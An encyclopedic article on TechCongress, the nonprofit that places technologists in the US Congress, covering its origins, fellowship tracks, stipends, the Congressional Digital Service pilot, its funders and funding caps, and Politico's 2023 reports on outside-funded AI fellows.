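# TechCongress: placing technologists in the US Congress

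## Why Congress lacked technologists, and how TechCongress began, 2013 to 2018

TechCongress is a Washington nonprofit that recruits engineers, computer scientists and other technologists and places them in the United States Congress as policy advisers for about a year. TechCongress pays each fellow a stipend, and the congressional office that takes the fellow, known as the host office, directs the work. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, founded the organisation in 2015, and the first two fellows arrived in January 2016.

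### How Congress lost expertise

Each senator and representative has a personal office, whose staff advise the member on votes, bills and hearings across every subject. Committees have their own staff, divided between the majority and minority parties. Most specialists work for the committees. Moore (2018), in *Solving the Tech Deficit on Capitol Hill*, recalled that aides in a member's office turn to friends and committee experts for help with difficult subjects. He had people to ask about health because the House health subcommittee employed three physicians while it was writing the Affordable Care Act.

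In their 1994 platform, the *Contract with America*, Republicans promised to cut committee staff by a third, and Speaker Newt Gingrich did so in the rules the new House adopted on its opening day in 1995. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) uses Congressional Research Service data to show that House committee staff fell 35 percent in a year, from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995. The number rose to 1,508 in 2010 but was down to 1,170 by 2023. These figures cover staff in every field, so they measure a general loss of capacity and do not show how many of the staff who left knew about technology.

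In the same year Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the agency it had created in 1972 to supply technical studies. The OTA was small, with a budget of $21.97 million and a staff of 190, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). Its board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, and approved studies that committee leaders requested. The agency produced about 750 reports in 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The House at first voted to move the OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service, with $15 million to pay for them. In the Senate, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina tried to save the office but lost 54 to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). The OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

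Part of the OTA's work later moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) dates the effort to build a technology assessment capability there from 2002. In 2019 the GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team, which has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement. Neither the OTA nor the GAO team was designed to fill the gap Moore encountered. The OTA took its requests from committee leaders, but an aide in a member's personal office with a vote coming up needed someone nearby to ask.

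### Moore and the cybersecurity bill

Moore got his first internship in 2004 with Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, because his father had once worked in the Senate and, as Moore later put it, opened the door. He then spent six years on Capitol Hill and became Waxman's legislative director, the aide in charge of a member's policy work. Waxman had chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of technology policy.

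Moore traces the origin of TechCongress to his work on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), a bill on how companies share information about cyber threats with the government. Civil liberties and other civil society groups wanted members to vote no because the bill did not require companies to anonymise their users' personal information first. Moore had to recommend a vote to Waxman, and for that he needed to know what counts as personally identifiable information and what anonymising it involves. He could find nobody in Congress able to explain either, so he asked a technology company.

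The bill would have settled what companies owed their users, and Moore's explanation of it came from a company. "And that made me deeply uncomfortable," he told Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. Moore (2021), in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, specified that the adviser was a company lobbyist. Moore is the only source for this story. He dated it to 2012 when he wrote about it in 2018 and to 2013 when he testified, but the substance was the same each time.

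He gave another example in TechCongress' *Applications Are Open. Help Us Build 21ist Century Government* (2015). After a briefing on wireless spectrum, the range of radio frequencies that the government allocates and auctions, an attendee asked a lobbyist whether Congress could create more spectrum. FedScoop's *Congress needs more tech expertise. This fellowship is trying to help out* also cites the debates that followed Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency.

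In 2015, after six years on the Hill and more than 250 conversations about technology policy, Moore knew of four congressional staff with formal technical training. By 2018 he had found seven among roughly 3,500 legislative staff, and in 2021 he estimated fewer than twenty. These are his own tallies rather than survey results, and he had an organisation to promote. But even if he missed several dozen people, the share of staff with technical training would still be tiny.

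Public agencies also had a severe shortage of technical workers, according to a report that the Ford and MacArthur foundations commissioned from Freedman Consulting, a Washington firm (Nextgov, *Government's IT Skills Shortage Points to a Future of Failure*, 2013). Moore cited the report in a 2015 interview (Daily Herald, *Ex-Hill staffer aims to boost tech pipeline to Capitol Hill*) and concluded from it that policymakers who lack subject knowledge cannot evaluate lobbyists' recommendations.

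Moore blamed the shortage mainly on how Congress hires. People reach staff jobs through campaigns, family connections and unpaid internships, and he put their first salary at $28,000. A mid-career engineer has no obvious way in. Moore proposed to copy the fellowships that had already given other professions a route into Congress. Since 1973, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had sent doctors, nurses and hospital administrators, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had sent scientists with doctorates.

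### From crowdfunding to New America

Waxman left office on 2 January 2015, and FedScoop reports that Moore had a written proposal the next day. He worked on it from San Francisco and spent about $12,000 of his savings in the first months. The first outside money was a $5,000 "flash grant" from the Shuttleworth Foundation, whose fellows can nominate people for grants with almost no conditions. Seamus Kraft of the OpenGov Foundation nominated Moore. In TechCongress' *Shuttleworth Funded*, Moore estimated that the grant would cover seven more weeks of rent, travel and food.

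At about the same time, Moore asked the public for $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo. *Help Me Launch TechCongress!* (Moore, 2015) budgeted $2,400 of it for a six-week course for start-ups and most of the rest for a conference trip and a shared office. He promised two fellows in January 2016 and hoped for 50 by 2020. The campaign raised $8,080 from 119 backers. TechCongress dates the campaign to June 2015, but its *2020 applications open* (2019) gives the launch date as 1 July. June is more likely, since the campaign page shows $7,790 already raised by 2 July.

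None of this could pay a fellow. The money came in the autumn, when the Open Technology Institute, part of the Washington think tank New America, absorbed the programme. According to Benton's *Tech fellows to embed with Congress* (2015), the institute would fund it through donations from Reid Hoffman, the investor who co-founded LinkedIn. Although the programme was meant to spare Congress from relying on technology companies, it began with money from a technology investor, though not from a company.

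In February 2016, *How Knight's continued support for NetGain* (Bracken, 2016) announced $250,000 from the Knight Foundation to New America for the fellowship. The grant was part of NetGain, a partnership of the Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Open Society and Mozilla foundations (Philanthropy New York, *Ford, Open Society and Others Join in Support of Public Interest Tech*, 2016). Ford also supported the 2017 and 2018 classes directly, and the Hewlett Foundation gave $150,000 in May 2017.

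Sources date TechCongress to either 2015 or 2016 because they count from different events. Moore told Bannan (2021), in *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*, that he founded the organisation in 2015 and that the first class started at the beginning of 2016. New America housed it throughout the period to 2018.

### The first three classes

In October 2015, TechCongress invited applications for three nine-month fellowships. More than 200 people applied in three weeks, according to New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016), and TechCongress chose two. After an orientation in January 2016, the two fellows met with offices and found placements, one with each party.

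JC Cannon spent 16 years at Microsoft, 12 of them on online privacy, before joining the Democratic minority staff of the House Ways and Means Health Subcommittee. There he worked on the privacy of electronic health records and on interoperability, the ability of different record systems to exchange data. John Costello, a Navy veteran who had researched Chinese defence and security, joined the Republican majority staff of the House Oversight subcommittee on information technology. TechCongress' *Meet the 2016 Congressional Innovation fellows* lists his subjects as cybersecurity, encryption, security standards across federal agencies, and the data breach at the US Office of Personnel Management.

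In a 2016 profile by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Cannon described mostly ordinary staff work. "The reality is you're not going to be sitting in a room" waiting for technology questions, he said. He wrote questions for a hearing, prepared the witnesses' biographies, took a piece of legislation through drafting, and organised a briefing on interoperability that aides to Nancy Pelosi attended.

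For 2017, TechCongress lengthened the fellowship to a year and doubled the class to four, with a stipend of $70,000. Nearly 200 people applied, according to its *Announcing our 2017 Congressional Innovation Fellows!* (2016). The 2018 class had six members from over 150 applicants, according to its *Announcing the 2018 class of Congressional Innovation Fellows!* (2017). The placements below come from TechCongress' *Three in the Senate, one in the House* (2017) and *Where our Fellows Landed in Congress!* (2018).

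| Class | Fellow and background | Host office | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sunmin Kim, technology editor with engineering training | Sen. Brian Schatz (Democrat) | Transport data, autonomous vehicles |
| 2017 | Chris Soghoian, technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union | Sen. Ron Wyden (Democrat) | Cybersecurity, surveillance |
| 2017 | Maurice Turner, city management and technology | Senate Homeland Security Committee, majority staff (Republican) | Cybersecurity |
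| 2017 | Joel Usher, entrepreneur formerly at the National Security Agency | House Oversight Committee, minority staff (Democratic) | Information technology |
| 2018 | Bukky Adebayo, product manager | Sen. Tom Udall (Democrat) | Emerging technology and inequality |
| 2018 | Collin Anderson, internet freedom researcher | Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Cybersecurity, human rights |
| 2018 | James Gimbi, investigator of computer breaches | Sen. Rand Paul (Republican) | Cybersecurity, defence |
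| 2018 | Robbie Narang, biotechnologist | House Ways and Means Health Subcommittee, minority staff (Democratic) | Biotechnology |
| 2018 | John Price, Army special operations veteran | Sen. Cory Gardner (Republican) | Cybersecurity, federal IT purchasing |
| 2018 | Jamie Sternlicht, robotics engineer | Not among the five placements announced | |

Cannon and Costello bring the known placements to 11, seven with Democrats and four with Republicans. The announced classes total 12 people, although Moore wrote in August 2018 that there had been 13 fellows. Schatz hired Kim and Wyden hired Soghoian as permanent staff when their fellowship year ended.

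### The 2018 evaluation

With the third class at work, Moore wanted to know how useful the fellows were to their offices and how they could become useful sooner. For the evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), David Shorr interviewed ten fellows: both from 2016, three from 2017 and five from 2018. He also interviewed seven senior staff who had supervised them, four Democrats and three Republicans.

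He asked the fellows which tools of congressional work they had used. Seven said they had worked on letters from members to agencies or companies, six on hearings, five on meetings with outside visitors, and only two on bills. Letters are quick to learn and send, whereas a bill can easily take longer than a fellow's one-year term. One fellow thought letters shamed recipients into acting, but another said that an office that really cared should legislate.

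The visitor meetings are the most relevant to Moore's original complaint. Lobbyists and company representatives visit some committee offices almost constantly, and both fellows and supervisors said it helped a great deal to have someone in the room who could tell when a technical claim was wrong. Shorr called the fellows in this role "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors". Supervisors also reported that fellows could take on real responsibility within a month or two. One rated them above some of the Robert Wood Johnson fellows, who tended to watch, and another preferred them to AAAS fellows, who had trouble leaving their research specialties.

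The weaknesses came mostly from fellows being new to politics. One fellow admitted that at first he probably made more work than he saved, because colleagues had to fix what he did. Another initially thought the endless conversations were a pretence of work. A supervisor said that fellows often lacked "the ability to apply a political filter", meaning a sense of whether a sound policy would get any attention or matter to voters at home. Some fellows had joined dysfunctional offices, and fellows urged TechCongress to give blunter advice about which offices to join.

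One of the fellows with the most policy experience doubted the premise of the programme, crediting success on the Hill to being "an activist more than a technologist". The fellow thought that an office could not use most of an engineer's deep knowledge. Shorr replied, partly on practical grounds, that too few technologists have a background in advocacy to fill a class, and suggested recruiting one or two each year to guide the others. The objection still has some force, because if fellows succeed mainly through political skill, their achievements are weak evidence for the value of technical training.

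Shorr wrote that he "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness", and he covered TechCongress's own operations in a separate, confidential report. He nevertheless called the programme's success "clearly evident" from its placements, the satisfaction of fellows and offices, and the two permanent hires. The satisfaction is weak evidence of success because everyone he interviewed had taken part in the programme, the 2018 fellows were only in their third month, and he had no comparison with similar offices that lacked a fellow. Counting letters and hearings cannot show whether an agency changed course or a member voted differently.

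The hires are better evidence, because an office that keeps a fellow must pay the salary from its own budget. TechCongress considered such hires the clearest success, since it aimed to persuade Congress to employ technologists itself. Two of the six fellows who had finished by then had stayed, both in the offices of Democratic senators.

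## How the fellowship works, and the tracks added from 2019

TechCongress now runs two versions of its fellowship. The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship is for mid-career people with at least eight years of work or graduate study, and the Congressional Innovation Fellowship is for early-career people with two to six years. Both groups start in January, train together and do the same kind of work in their host offices. Senior fellows stay until December and early-career fellows until October.

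### Applying

Applicants must move to Washington, and must be US citizens or qualify for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which defers the deportation of some immigrants who came to the country as children. They need neither a security clearance nor an engineering degree, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, but they must have professional experience of creating or analysing technology, or of implementing technology policy. Graduate study counts towards the years of experience, but internships do not. People with seven years of experience can apply to both tracks and let TechCongress choose between the two.

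Each applicant sends two essays, a technology policy memo, a résumé without a name and contact details for two references. A technical selection panel scores the applications on motivation, qualifications and the ability to explain technical ideas, according to TechCongress's *Selection Timeline*. Anonymity ends after this first round. TechCongress staff then choose whom to interview, first for 20 minutes and later for 45, before checking references and deciding who gets an offer. The process takes eight to ten weeks.

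Moore told a House committee that 865 people applied to TechCongress's programmes in the year to April 2021. TechCongress pays $500 to anyone who nominates a successful candidate from an underrepresented group. It also lets applicants use AI. Khan, who runs recruitment, writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (2026) that a ban would not stop them, but reports being able to tell when a language model has written the personal answers.

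### From orientation to a host office

Sixteen fellows arrived in January 2026 for three weeks of orientation. In the first week, they mapped the interest groups around Congress and studied committee jurisdictions and the path of a bill, according to TechCongress (2026). In the second, they learned to write memos and letters and to plan a hearing. Former fellows led them through case studies on algorithmic accountability and national data privacy. The class also visited the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts answer fellows' questions during the year.

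Orientation ended on 29 January with a launch event on Capitol Hill, where the fellows met staff from offices that might want them. Fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate nonprofit that also places technology fellows in government, also attended.

Offices and fellows then choose each other. TechCongress emails House and Senate offices the fellows' names, biographies and contact details, and encourages fellows to approach offices themselves. According to TechCongress's *How to host a fellow*, an office can interview as many people as it likes under its own hiring process. It can take only one fellow, so it makes one offer at a time, which the fellow can turn down. The office does not need TechCongress's approval.

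TechCongress's guides allow two and a half to three weeks for interviews, but in 2026 they ran through February and March. An early-career fellow who starts work at the end of March has only seven months left in the office, which is little time for legislation. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a bill passed. It judges success more by what fellows learn and whether they know what they want to do next.

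TechCongress says that equal numbers of fellows join Democratic and Republican offices. It cannot veto an offer or make a fellow accept one, so it has to rely on recruitment and introductions to achieve this balance. *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by Siegel Family Endowment, a TechCongress funder, describes an effort to recruit people of differing political views for each class. But the first three classes leaned Democratic, and the 15 fellows placed in 2026 could not be split evenly.

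TechCongress' guide also says that every fellow has found a placement, but the same sentence gives the total number of fellows as 95, a figure the program passed years ago, so the claim may not cover recent classes. Sixteen fellows arrived in 2026, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) announced placements for 15 without explaining the difference.

A host office has few obligations. It assigns a senior staff member to supervise the fellow and arranges a badge and email account, as it would for an employee. A Senate office must also register the fellow with the Ethics Committee within 30 days and file a form every quarter. Congressional ethics rules forbid the office from adding to the stipend. In 2021 Moore asked the House to make clear that offices could lend fellows a desk, laptop and phone, and to let offices sponsor security clearances. Committees that handle classified material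 can be reluctant to take fellows without a clearance.

An office cannot normally host TechCongress fellows two years in a row. TechCongress gives an ethical reason, that fellows should not replace full-time employees. The rule also prevents an office from meeting a permanent need with a succession of free TechCongress fellows. If it wants to keep the expertise, it has to hire someone or look to another programme.

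After signing a conflict-of-interest statement, fellows work much as other office staff do. TechCongress urges offices to assign them technology policy, but the office and fellow can agree on other subjects. Julie Lin, a former Microsoft hardware engineer who became a fellow in 2022, found no training plan like those at large companies. "You just get thrown in," she told TechCongress, and she learned much of what she needed to know by word of mouth. Halfway through the term, TechCongress brings the class together to discuss jobs, and fellows later get up to three sessions with a career coach.

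### Stipends

TechCongress has raised the stipend for both tracks, and the early-career rate has risen faster, as the annual rates in the table show. Ulearngo's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship in US Congress, 2019*, a repost of the advertisement, gives the 2019 mid-career rate, and a recruiting message from TechCongress gives the 2020 one. NYU ITP's *CALL* (2019) and NYU ITP's *CALL* (2020), notices on a New York University jobs board, give the early-career terms for those years. TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*, a listing from late 2025, gives both rates for 2026. TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* and TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* give the 2027 rates.

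| Class | Mid-career | Early-career |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $80,000 | According to need |
| 2020 | $82,400 | $55,000 |
| 2026 | $96,720 | $73,500 |
| 2027 | $100,600 | $78,000 |

Between 2020 and 2027, the mid-career stipend rate rose 22 percent and the early-career rate rose 42 percent. Early-career fellows are paid for ten months, so at the 2027 rate of $6,500 a month they receive $65,000 rather than the full annual amount. Senior fellows can extend their stipends by a month while they look for work, and other fellows by two weeks.

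Both tracks have the same benefits for 2027. TechCongress pays up to $425 a month towards health insurance, up to $2,000 each for relocation, travel and the first month's housing, and $500 for professional clothes. In 2019 the health supplement was $400 a month, and the relocation and travel allowances were $2,500 each. Joining still means a pay cut for some mid-career engineers, and Moore testified that some applicants were willing to give up more than $100,000 a year.

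### How the two tracks developed

The original mid-career fellowship had grown to eight people by 2019, according to i360Gov's *New TechCongress fellows come from industry, defense and government tech roles*. The early-career track started in 2018 as a pilot called Congressional Innovation Scholars. TechCongress had spent nearly 18 months talking to universities, where computer science and engineering professors estimated that five to ten percent of their students were strongly interested in public policy. Those students had no established route into government, according to TechCongress' *Announcing the Inaugural Congressional Innovation Scholar* (2018).

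The first Scholar was Katherine Pratt, a doctoral student in electrical engineering who studied the security of brain-computer interfaces. Her placement was a pilot to test whether a student could do useful work in Congress in only six months. Seven offices competed for Pratt, who chose her own representative, Suzan DelBene of Washington, and helped DelBene introduce a privacy bill. TechCongress declared the pilot a success and expanded it. But Pratt had already spent four years as an Air Force officer, explaining technical problems with the F-35 fighter to people without technical training, so TechCongress could not tell from her placement how a more typical student would do.

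TechCongress chose two Scholars from more than 100 applicants in 2019, according to its *Announcing our 2019 Congressional Innovation Scholars* (2019). One of them, Katerina Sedova, had worked at Microsoft for 13 years before returning to university, so the track was then for recent students of any age. In 2020 TechCongress took six Scholars for ten months each.

TechCongress brought in its first combined class of Fellows and Scholars in 2022, according to its *Announcing our 2022 Fellows*. The tracks got their present names later that year. In August, the Social Science Research Council's event notice *Join the Congressional Innovation Scholars Program* (2022) still used "Scholars", but by December DemCast (2022) listed a Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship for mid-career people and a Congressional Innovation Fellowship for early-career people. In documents from before the change,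 "Congressional Innovation Fellowship" means the mid-career track.

Moore at first expected technologists to work on hard problems for a year and return to industry. He told Siegel Family Endowment that he later came to see the year as a route into permanent staff jobs, because people became much more useful the longer they stayed. He put a fellow's output at one unit in the first year, three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. These figures are his impression rather than measurements, though the 2018 evaluation also found that new fellows needed time to learn the politics.

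Until 2023 TechCongress usually took two classes a year, in January and June. From 2024 it tried a single larger class, partly to improve the fellows' experience and give its staff time to plan, according to TechCongress (2025). It also cited the growth of AI, and in the same year announced a one-time AI Safety Fellowship for placements in federal agencies. The congressional class has stayed smaller than TechCongress wanted. It placed 14 fellows in 2025. It aimed for 20 in 2026 but started the year with 16, even after accepting more applications late in 2025 without advertising them widely.

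### The Congressional Digital Service Fellowship

When the pandemic reached Congress in March 2020, much of its routine work still depended on paper and personal contact. Members introduced bills by placing them in the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor. Interns and staff kept walking from office to office to collect signatures as the virus spread.

At the end of April TechCongress opened applications for a small technical team to help. It modeled the team on the US Digital Service, which President Obama created in the executive branch in 2014 after the failed launch of HealthCare.gov. Moore hoped the fellowship would be a "proof of concept for the long-standing proposal" to build such a team inside Congress, according to Nextgov's *Amid Pandemic, Congressional Digital Service Fellowship Launches to Improve Legislative Branch IT* (2020). More than 260 people applied in 12 days, TechCongress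 reported in *Announcing the 2020 Congressional Innovation Scholars and Digital Service Fellows* (2020).

TechCongress chose a team of four, led by Leisel Bogan, who had been a senior fellow in Senator Mark Warner's office. The others were Alex Prokop, a software engineer who had worked on rebuilding HealthCare.gov; Britney Lyons, a designer and researcher; and Johncarlo Cerna, a recent computer science graduate. Jennie Kam joined later. TechCongress announced an eight-month programme but later described it as lasting ten.

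The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress hosted the fellows and lent them to three offices that serve the whole House: the Clerk, the House's information technology department and the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises members' offices on dealing with whistleblowers. The fullest account of their work is their own. According to Bogan, Prokop and colleagues (2022), in *The Congressional Digital Service Pilot Report*, they worked on these projects:

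- **Electronic bills.** The Clerk's staff built an electronic hopper over one weekend in April 2020, before TechCongress had recruited anyone. A fellow later suggested technical and design improvements and made a proof of concept.
- **Digital signatures.** A Senate aide had created a signature tool years earlier, and it grew into a system called Quill. As House staff adapted Quill, two fellows promoted it to members' offices and commented on its features.
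- **Constituent mail.** Fellows helped to assess the systems that offices use to track letters and emails from voters, and advised on privacy and cloud computing.
- **Whistleblowers.** An engineer advised on guidelines for keeping information confidential and studied whether commercial whistleblowing software could work in the House.

They also advised on the committee's website and final report, and checked how well people with disabilities could use congressional websites. The fellows mostly improved or tested systems that House staff already had.

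In January 2022 Catherine Szpindor, the chief administrative officer of the House, told the same committee that her office would create a House Digital Service, according to the think tank ITIF (2022). She planned to hire technical experts and bring in fellows from other agencies and the private sector (Jones, *House of Representatives to launch new digital services team*). The service is a permanent part of her office. Jennifer Hernandez, a TechCongress fellow from the January 2022 class, worked there (TechCongress, *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows*).

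In *The Congressional Digital Service Fellowship*, TechCongress claims a "catalytic part" in the creation of the service. The Belfer Center's biography of Bogan, *Leisel Bogan*, goes further and says the pilot "resulted in" the service. Derek Kilmer, the Democrat who chaired the modernisation committee, used the same words about the fellows' small successes at a June 2022 hearing (House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, *Congress and Technology*, 2022). His support carries weight because he followed the project from inside the House, but his committee had hosted the fellows, so he was praising its work as well as theirs.

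The idea of a congressional digital service predated the fellowship. In March 2019, Majority Leader Steny Hoyer told the committee that he and the Republican leader Kevin McCarthy were committed to creating one. Bogan and colleagues attribute the idea to several people, including Hoyer's aide Steve Dwyer and Seamus Kraft, who had nominated Moore for his first grant in 2015. In April 2021, Hoyer thanked the committee for successfully piloting the idea and said he hoped for a permanent version.

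The pilot gave House officials a working example of something their leaders already wanted, and it probably made Szpindor's decision easier. The evidence doesn't rule out that the House would have acted without the fellows, so "catalytic" is a fair description but "resulted in" is too strong.

The service has since expanded beyond the pilot's projects. Ward (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, described a trial called CaseCompass, in which 14 members' offices used an AI system to anonymise and sort constituents' requests for help with federal agencies. Offices can then see which agencies cause the most trouble, and where. Ward, who directs the service, also proposed that the House take control of constituent data now held by a few software vendors.

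Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen wrote a provision in the defence authorisation act for 2020 that allowed the Pentagon to place people with scientific and technical training in its own offices and in Congress for a year, as federal employees. Moore testified that the senators modelled this government-funded programme on TechCongress. The text of the law does not mention TechCongress, so the claim relies on his testimony.

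### Independence, new subjects and the states

TechCongress left New America in 2021 and became an independent organisation. Moore is still executive director. TechCongress lists Amy Studdart as managing director. She was previously interim director of the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Grace McKinney, the deputy director, handles placements and formerly worked at the US Digital Service. Mallory Strawn is chief operating officer. The two listed members of TechCongress's board are Laura Moy, a Georgetown law professor who once worked at New America, and John Yaros, a former fellow.

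In its early years TechCongress looked for people with science or engineering degrees or experience. Khan explains that it widened the search as technology became part of debates about housing and health, and it has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists. Its first climate technology fellow, Shourya Jain, joined in 2025. For 2026 it invited specialists in climate technology, digital public services, criminal justice and space, but the late 2025 listing had science and innovation in place of criminal justice. The 2026 class included one fellow in climate and one in government innovation. For 2027 the additional subjects are climate and energy, government innovation, and how government funds and conducts science. TechCongress hopes to fill one or two places from these fields, so most fellows will still have conventional technology backgrounds.

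TechCongress has also begun to advise groups building their own fellowships in state legislatures, while its own fellows continue to go to Congress. In October 2025 it and S&T Impact Advisory Group, which supports science advice programmes, held a two-day forum in Washington for people from 14 states. Some already ran fellowships with a technology component, and others had grants from the National Conference of State Legislatures to plan one. They worked on budgets and recruitment, and named fundraising as their biggest problem.

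Applications for the 2027 class closed in June 2026. TechCongress planned to finalize the class by mid-November, and the fellows are due to begin orientation in early January 2027.

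## Funders, the 2023 dispute over AI fellows, and the AI Safety Fellowship

TechCongress pays for its stipends and staff with donations. In 2024 it received $4,627,000 in contributions and $723 in investment income, according to *Techcongress Foundation*, ProPublica's summary of its tax filings. It spent $2,894,706 that year, up from $2,369,459 in 2022, its first full year outside New America.

### Donors since independence

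The grant information in the table comes from the funders' own records: the Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* (2021) and its entries for 2022, 2023 and 2024, the Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation*, the Ford Foundation's *General support to manage a Congressional Innovation Fellows program* (2023), the Knight Foundation's *Communities*, and the New Venture Fund's *NVF 2024 Public Disclosure Copy* (2025).

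| Funder | Awarded | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett | October 2021 | $250,000 | 24 months |
| Hewlett | May 2022 | $200,000 | 12 months |
| Knight | May 2022 (announced) | $2,500,000 | Not stated; goals run to 2026 |
| Hewlett | July 2023 | $500,000 | 24 months |
| Packard | 2023 | $450,000 | 36 months |
| Ford | November 2023 | $615,000 | 12 months |
| Hewlett | September 2024 | $250,000 | 24 months |
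| New Venture Fund | 2024 | $850,000 | Not stated |
| Packard | 2026 | $450,000 | 40 months |

Knight is the largest known donor. According to TechCongress, Knight wanted its 2022 grant to bring 60 technologists to Congress by 2026, raise the number of fellows from 16 to 24 a year and have a third of them become permanent staff. TechCongress says it had sent 65 fellows to Congress at the time and has now sent 130, so it has probably met the first goal. It has missed the second, with 14 fellows in 2025 and 16 in 2026. A FedScoop article that TechCongress reposted gives a much higher target of about 120 fellows, and puts Knight's support up to 2022 at $3.9 million.

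Hewlett's four grants total $1.2 million. They and both Packard grants are for general support, so TechCongress can decide how to use the money. The Hewlett Foundation's *For Organizational Planning* records another grant, of unknown size, to help TechCongress become a permanent organisation. Democracy Fund's *TechCongress Foundation* lists no amount or date, and the size of Siegel Family Endowment's support is also unclear.

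Some of the money came through intermediaries. Cause IQ's database entry *Techcongress Foundation* lists $622,825 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, but does not name the donor. The New Venture Fund also manages money for other funders. The Ford Foundation's *For the administration of the Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund* (2024) lists a $1.5 million grant to the New Venture Fund in October 2024 to run a technology fund that several foundations share. The New Venture Fund's filing gives the purpose of its $850,000 grant to TechCongress only as "technology and innovation", so it is unclear whether that money came from the shared fund.

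Open Philanthropy, which has funded many of the AI fellows in Washington and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, has made no known grant to TechCongress. Public records cannot completely rule one out, because the donor at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation is unnamed.

InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a critical profile, questions the organisation's claim to be nonpartisan. It describes New America and Ford as left-of-center and notes that Moore worked for a Democrat and organised training for Democratic staff. This is accurate, but it concerns the founder and early backers and is weak evidence of how fellows behave in Republican offices.

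### Testing the funding rules

According to TechCongress' *About Us*, the organization accepts no money from technology companies or other corporations, and no funder may provide more than 25 percent of its budget. Another listing puts the cap at 20 percent. Funders have no say in who becomes a fellow, how fellows train or which offices they join.

The ban on corporate funding does not cover fortunes made in technology. William Hewlett and David Packard, the founders of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, also set up the two foundations that bear their names. The ban is meant to prevent conflicts of interest with funders that sell products Congress might regulate, and neither foundation does.

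The cap is harder to check because TechCongress does not define "budget". The 25 percent limit for 2024 was about $724,000 if "budget" means annual spending, or about $1.16 million if it means revenue.

Ford's $615,000 grant is the easiest to check against a cap because it covered a single year, starting in October 2023. It equals 24.9 percent of TechCongress's spending in 2023 and 21.2 percent in 2024. Both shares are below a 25 percent cap but above a 20 percent one. The New Venture Fund's $850,000 equals 29 percent of 2024 spending, though that money may have come from several funders.

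The biggest question is who gave TechCongress a grant of more than $1.3 million in 2024. Impala's *TechCongress Foundation*, another database, reports the grant without naming the funder. The grant equals at least 45 percent of TechCongress's spending that year and 28 percent of its revenue. Impala lists Knight, the New Venture Fund and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as 2024 funders. Knight is the most likely source because the known grants from the other two are smaller, but Impala shows the public only part of its data. Kindora's *John S and James L Knight Foundation* lists a Knight grant of $1,280,000 to TechCongress under 2025, but the year and amount both differ from Impala's.

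A multi-year grant could explain the apparent breach, because nonprofits often record the whole of such a grant as revenue in the year the funder commits it. Spread over two years, $1.3 million would be $650,000 a year, or 22 percent of 2024 spending. Knight's 2022 grant, spread over four years, would be $625,000 a year, or 26 percent of TechCongress's spending in 2022, 25 percent in 2023 and 22 percent in 2024. If Knight gave both grants and the payments overlapped, its share would have been well above the cap for a time.

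TechCongress finished 2024 with $6.2 million in net assets, enough to cover more than two years of spending at that year's rate. This is consistent with it having received or recorded money meant for later years, so it may have kept to the 25 percent cap, but nobody outside the organisation can confirm that without payment schedules. A 20 percent cap looks much less plausible.

### Politico's reports on AI fellows

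In late 2023, Politico published two reports by Brendan Bordelon on congressional AI staff whose salaries came from outside Congress. Neither report was mainly about TechCongress.

The first report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, appeared on 13 October and was about Horizon. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first class. Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that the government license companies working on advanced AI.

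Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to the companies that such laws would affect. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's programme officers sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain.

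Critics also worried about Open Philanthropy's long-standing focus on the possibility that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that this focus would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought licensing would favour the few companies able to afford it. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the rules would impose extra costs on those same rich companies. He denied that the organisation, its funders or its grantees acted for profit, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

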